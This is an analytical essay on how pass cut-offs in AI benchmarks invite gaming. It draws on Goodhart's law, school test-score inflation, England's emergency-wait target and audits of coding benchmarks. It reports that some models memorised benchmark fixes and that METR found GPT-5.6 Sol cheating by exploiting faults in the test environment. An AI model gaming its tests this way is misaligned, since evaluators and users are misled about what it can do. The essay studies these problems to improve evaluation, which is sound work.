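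OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has a section headed "Professional outputs that match industry standards". The heading may refer only to format, since OpenAI trained the model to follow professionals' templates for slides and spreadsheets. If it refers to quality, a gain of 6.2 points over an older model can't support the claim, because both models could be above the professionals or both below them. The claim would need a win rate against professionals on the new tasks, with ties reported separately.

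## What changes when the cut-off becomes a target

A system that answers 80% of questions correctly in the long run has a 13% chance of reaching an 85% cut-off on a 100-question test, assuming the developer tests it once and reports the result either way. A developer who wants to announce a pass can keep testing, and can also choose what to work on with the cut-off in mind.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which turning a measure into a target breaks its link to what people care about: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In the paper's basic model, a regulator cares about a goal G but can see only a measure M, so it accepts every case in which M is at least some cut-off c. For an AI test, G is the ability and M is the score.

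### Regressional Goodhart: twenty tries at 85%

In the regressional variant, the measure equals the goal plus some random error, so picking the highest scores also favors lucky errors. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of a system by changing its prompts and settings. None of the changes affects its ability, so every version has the same true accuracy of 80%. The developer tests each version on 100 questions, and the random errors in their scores are independent.

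The chance that one variant scores below 85% is about 0.871. The chance that all 20 do is 0.871²⁰, or about 6%, so the chance that at least one reaches the cut-off is about 94%. The best of the 20 will score about 87% on average, but its true rate is still 80%, and that is its expected score on a new set of questions.

Five tries would give a 50% chance of at least one pass, and ten would give 75%. Real variants of one system tend to miss the same questions, which lowers these figures. If all 20 gave identical answers, the chance would be only 13%.

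Manheim and Garrabrant say that nobody can avoid this effect while using an imperfect measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which illustrates it with a basketball team that picks players by height alone, considers it the easiest variant to beat, because one can use Bayes' rule to discount a high score. Suppose the variants do differ, with true rates that average 80% and have a standard deviation of 3 points. The error on 100 questions has a standard deviation of 4. The share of any lead that is likely to be real is

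3² / (3² + 4²) = 0.36

so the best estimate for a variant that scores 85 is 80 + 0.36 × 5, or about 82. Outsiders can only make this correction if they know how much the variants really differ, which they could estimate from all 20 scores. If those scores have a standard deviation of only about 4, chance alone would explain it, and the winner is probably no better than the rest. A developer who publishes only the winning score removes the evidence.

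El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the harm from heavy selection also depends on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. If they are common enough, pushing the measure higher can be useless for the goal (a "weak" Goodhart's law) or harmful to it (a "strong" one). Luck on a 100-question test rarely adds more than ten points, but leaked answers could add nothing for most systems and thirty points for one. The top score in a large field would then probably belong to that system.

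### The other three variants

Extremal Goodhart happens when selection pushes a measure into a range where its earlier relationship to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of instruments that read too low in winds stronger than they were built for. Suppose a committee finds that test scores rise with the quality of real work among systems that score between 50 and 75. If it then sets the cut-off at 90, it has no evidence about systems at that level. If the answer key is wrong for 15 of the test's 100 questions, a system that answers every question correctly will score 85, and only a system that gives some of the key's wrong answers can pass. *Embedded Agency* describes this variant as harder to anticipate, since behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

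In causal Goodhart, someone changes the score by a route that bypasses the goal. The simplest of Manheim and Garrabrant's cases is a teacher who alters the grades. In another, a teacher trains general test-taking skills, which raises scores on two tests but probably makes each a poorer guide to the other. A developer could similarly gain six points by training a model on a benchmark's answer format, without making it any better at the work. (If the model had been losing marks only for its format, though, the training makes its score more accurate.)

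Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own aims. In the standard story, which may not be true, British officials in India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Similarly, if a ministry buys only systems that score at least 85 on a public test, a vendor might train its system on reworded copies of the questions. The vendor can exploit any of the other three mechanisms. The problem is harder because the vendor will respond again when the ministry changes the test.

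### Why effort goes to cases just below the line

Suppose a school has a pass mark of 60 and enough tutoring time to raise one pupil's expected score by 3 points. Each pupil's test score varies around their expected score with a standard deviation of 5.

| Expected score | Chance of passing | After tutoring | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.1% | 0.8% | under 1 |
| 57 | 27% | 50% | 23 |
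| 75 | 99.9% | almost 100% | about 0.1 |

All three pupils would learn the same amount, but if the school counts only passes, tutoring the middle pupil is worth more than 30 times as much as tutoring the weakest.

Neal and Schanzenbach's *Left Behind by Design* (2010) found this pattern in Chicago's public schools. It studied district reforms in 1996 and the federal No Child Left Behind Act, which took effect there in 2002. Both pressed schools to get pupils over a proficiency line. Reading and mathematics scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range but not among the least academically advantaged. The line was stricter in some grades and years than in others, and the results suggest that teachers gave more attention to pupils near whichever line applied at the time.

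The gains in the middle may well have been real learning, but they show that a cut-off can determine who benefits. A developer whose system scores 82 against a cut-off of 85 has a similar reason to spend the next month on that benchmark, even if the system scores 40 on a more useful one.

### Marking at the line: the New York Regents exams

New York's high-school students take the Regents exams, which are marked out of 100. During the 2000s, students could earn the lowest diploma with a score of 55 in each of five core subjects, but needed 65 in all five for a more prestigious one. Teachers at the student's own school marked the exams. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019) examined about 1.63 million of these exams, taken by some 515,000 New York City students between 2004 and 2010.

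Without interference, the number of students at each score should change smoothly from one score to the next. Dee and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out scores near the cut-offs of 55 and 65, and used it to predict the counts at those scores. Fewer students than predicted scored just below each cut-off, and more than predicted scored at or just above it. They estimate that teachers had inflated 43.9% of the scores that would otherwise have fallen just short, or about 6% of all exams.

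Two reforms support this explanation. In 2011 the state told schools to stop re-marking exams that had just missed the line, and the inflation fell by about 80%. In 2012 it had teachers from other schools do the marking, and the inflation disappeared. If the exams' design had caused the bumps, changing the markers should not have removed them.

Teachers don't seem to have inflated scores because of pressure on their schools. Dee and colleagues found that neither school ratings nor performance pay explained the pattern, and they argue that many teachers wanted to spare students the consequences of failing. An inflated score raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points, but it lowered the chance of completing the requirements for a more advanced diploma by about 10 points, apparently because some students moved on without learning the basics. Inflating a score could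 therefore help a student who might have dropped out but harm one who could have retaken the course and gone further.

### The four-hour target in English hospitals

A target can distort behaviour and still do more good than harm. From 2004, English emergency departments had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of patients within four hours of arrival. The threshold was later lowered to 95%. According to NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*, hospitals faced financial penalties for missing the target and managers risked losing their jobs.

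*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) estimated the effects of the four-hour target from the way departure times bunched around it, much as Dee and colleagues used the bunching of exam scores. Affected patients spent 21 minutes less in the emergency department. Doctors also treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them to hospital. Because an admission counted as meeting the target, some of those admitted would probably otherwise have gone home. Mortality nevertheless fell by 14%.

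Either the shorter waits or the extra admissions could have saved those lives. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* reports that mortality fell most in the patient groups whose waits fell most, and that the fall was unrelated to admissions. The researchers acknowledge in a column for VoxEU that this comparison between groups doesn't prove cause and effect. The 14% figure also depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the target, since nobody ran a trial.

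The difference from the Regents exams probably comes from what people were measuring. Waiting in a crowded department can itself be harmful, so a hospital that hurries patients through only to meet its target may still help them, whereas changing a student's score from 63 to 67 doesn't teach the student anything. Most AI benchmarks are like the exams in this respect, because nobody needs the answers to the test questions.

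### OpenAI's audits of two coding tests

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source projects. A model receives a description of a bug and the code from before the repair, and its changes must pass tests that it can't see. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after software engineers screened a larger collection for faulty problems. By early 2026 the best score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier.

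OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines 138 problems that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded particular details, such as a function name that the description never mentioned, and so rejected correct solutions.
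- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole set. It represents about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. If no model could solve those without prior exposure to the answers, the highest score possible without it would be about 84%. A 90% cut-off would then be an example of extremal Goodhart, because it would exclude good programmers and admit models that had been exposed to the answers.

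Some models had memorized material from the benchmark. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI judged almost impossible. For one of these, its reasoning included a detail that the tests required but the problem description left out. That detail was in the software's release notes. OpenAI concluded that higher scores no longer reflected meaningful improvement, stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro.

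OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation in July, after about five months. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 problems in the public part of SWE-bench Pro as suspicious. AI agents reviewed the flagged problems, with a researcher making the final decision, and this review classed 200 as broken. Software engineers, five to a problem, classed 249 as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken overall. Reviewers looked closely only at the problems the filter had flagged, so they would have missed any broken ones it didn't flag.

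The best score on that set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the problems are broken, a model that solved every sound problem and no broken ones would score 70%, so at least 10 of the 80 points came from broken problems. Some of those points may come from tests that check too little and so let incomplete repairs pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all the problems, and the agents in 4.1%. Other points could come from lucky guesses and prior knowledge.

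### Defects, exposure and aiming

Three different problems can make a score misleading, and the audits provide better evidence for some than for others.

| Problem | Effect on the score | Does anyone have to aim at it? | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects in the test | Up or down | No | Have experts review the questions and answer key |
| Exposure to the answers | Usually up | No | Look for recall, and compare with new questions |
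| Aiming at the score | Usually up | Yes | Ask for every attempt, and compare with other tests and real work |

OpenAI's audits found many defects in both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. They found clear exposure in Verified, and rarer, milder cases in Pro. Developers can expose a model to the problems unintentionally, because the problems come from public code and models train on public code. The audits don't establish that any developer deliberately trained for a score, though it would be surprising if none had done so for the standard coding test in product announcements.

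They also don't measure how many points exposure added. OpenAI found that models which had seen a problem were more likely to solve it, but a model could recognise a few dozen problems and still have improved greatly at programming. The claim that rising scores had stopped meaning much is plausible for the last few points below the ceiling, but weaker for the whole rise in scores.

The problems also make each other worse. Knowing the original repair helps most when the tests require a detail that the task doesn't state, because skill alone isn't enough to work it out. Correcting these defects would therefore also reduce the advantage of having seen the repair.

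### When the model does the aiming

A model can itself cheat to raise its score during a test. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's software tasks, using the time-horizon method described earlier. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as trying to score by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids, instead of solving the problem as intended.

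The result depends almost entirely on how METR treats those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval extends to more than five working years. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

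If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below that line under the usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, and above it under the other two. The usual rule is right for a claim that a model can do honest work, because an employer wants the job done as specified. It could be too lenient for a limit on dangerous abilities, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it properly, and finding a way round the rules also takes some skill. The 270-hour figure, which counts cheating as success, would be too high, because cheating doesn't show that the model could have finished the intended task.

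METR relied on other evidence, namely the general trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That seems reasonable, although the scores came from the company under evaluation. METR also notes that its prompts and the wording of its tasks can affect how often a model cheats. A reported horizon therefore needs to come with the harness and the scoring rule, just as Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores do.

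### What the remedies can fix

The New York reforms are the best evidence for any remedy. They kept the cut-offs at 55 and 65 but took the marking away from people who knew the students, and the inflation stopped. For AI, this suggests that someone who doesn't benefit from a pass should run the test. That person also has to be free to publish the results. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for its post. It says the review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could have blocked any that relied on private information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

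Testers can guard against exposure by keeping their questions private. OpenAI now recommends benchmarks that experts write privately, as they did for GDPval. Private questions also remove the advantage of picking the luckiest of 20 variants, provided that the developer chooses its variant before the test and gets a single attempt. If it can submit all 20 to the private test and announce the best result, the chance of a false pass is 94% again. Where repeated attempts are unavoidable, the tester can require a higher score. With 20 attempts at 100 questions and a required score of 91, the chance that any of the 80% systems passes would be below 5%.

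Outsiders can't find mistakes in questions they can't see, so a privately written test might be as faulty as SWE-bench Pro without their knowing. The tester could let independent reviewers examine the questions confidentially, or publish each set after using it. Keeping questions private also doesn't stop a developer from training for a familiar format.

New questions need a new human sample, since people may find them harder or easier than the old ones. The human scores also help show whether a system was prepared for the old questions in particular. Suppose a system falls from 88 on the old questions to 79 on the new ones, while people fall from 84 to 82. The new questions are apparently a little harder, which accounts for about two points of the system's drop. The other seven are probably due to preparation for the old set. With only 100 questions in each set, chance could easily produce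 a drop of that size, so this comparison needs closer to 1,000 in each.

Publishing all the scores reduces the reward for getting just over a cut-off and makes it easier to see when someone has done so. Dee and colleagues could detect the inflation only because they had every score, not just the pass rate. Someone who has to approve or reject a system still needs a rule, though, and if the tester doesn't provide a cut-off, a headline writer may choose one.

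Using several cut-offs helps if they apply to different measures and a system has to pass them all. A system with a 13% chance of passing one test by luck has about a 0.2% chance of passing three independent ones. If any one pass is enough for an announcement, the chance rises to 34%. According to the King's Fund, a health-policy charity, a review of England's emergency standards proposed two new targets, one for how soon staff assess each patient and one for how soon the most critically ill complete a package of treatment. Those would catch a hospital that hurries simple cases through and leaves serious ones waiting. Adding cut-offs on the same scale is less useful. New York had cut-offs at 55 and 65, and scores bunched at both, with small bumps at 75 and 85, which some colleges and schools used as requirements.

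### The case for a fixed line

Despite these problems, a fixed cut-off is useful because nobody can move it after seeing the result. A critic who said in January that 85% would show expert ability can't easily demand 95% in June once a machine scores 86%, and a developer whose system scores 83% can't decide that 80% was the sensible standard.

A fixed cut-off also makes decline visible. According to an emergency-medicine briefing on PoliticsHome, English hospitals met the four-hour standard from 2004–05 until 2013–14 and have failed to meet it since 2015. If officials had reset the standard every year to match hospitals' performance, that failure would have been much harder to see. Two emergency consultants, Adrian Boyle and Ian Higginson, argue in Medical Xpress' *Should we scrap the target of a maximum 4-hour wait* (2017) that no realistic alternative exists for keeping departments running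 smoothly. Their argument is stronger for hospitals, where the target seems to have saved lives, than for AI tests, where no similar evidence supports the cut-off.

What stops people from moving the standard is the commitment in advance, and they can commit to something other than a number. For a claim about reading chest scans, a tester could publish these rules before anyone sits the test:

1. The reference population is radiologists with at least two years' practice, and the sample is 60 of them, recruited in a stated way.
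2. The radiologists and the system answer the same new questions, which neither has seen.
3. The developer names one version and one harness, and gets one attempt.
4. Cheating counts as failure, and the tester reports how often it happened.
5. The system passes if the 95% interval for the difference rules out its being more than five points below the radiologists' average.

If the radiologists average 84 one year and 81 on a harder set the next, the score a system needs will fall by about three points without anyone choosing to lower it. This moving cut-off constrains critics and developers as much as a fixed number would, and it still matches its label. Nobody can train for an exact score in advance, though a developer can still train for that kind of question.

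People can abuse a procedure too. A developer could specify an unusually weak reference population from the start, or leave the rule for excluding participants vague enough to adjust later. Outsiders will find a page of rules harder to check than a single number. The cut-off could also fall because radiologists have become worse, perhaps from relying on AI. Reusing some private questions each year would help to reveal that, since a drop in scores on the same questions can't be due to a harder test.

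For parity claims, it is better to fix the procedure than the number, because human parity is a comparison with people and no number can stay correct when the questions change. A fixed number makes more sense for a minimum requirement or a safety limit, which is meant to prevent a certain amount of harm however well people score. That number will still sometimes be wrong, so the body that sets it can say in advance what evidence would justify changing it, and relax it only for systems that nobody has tested yet.
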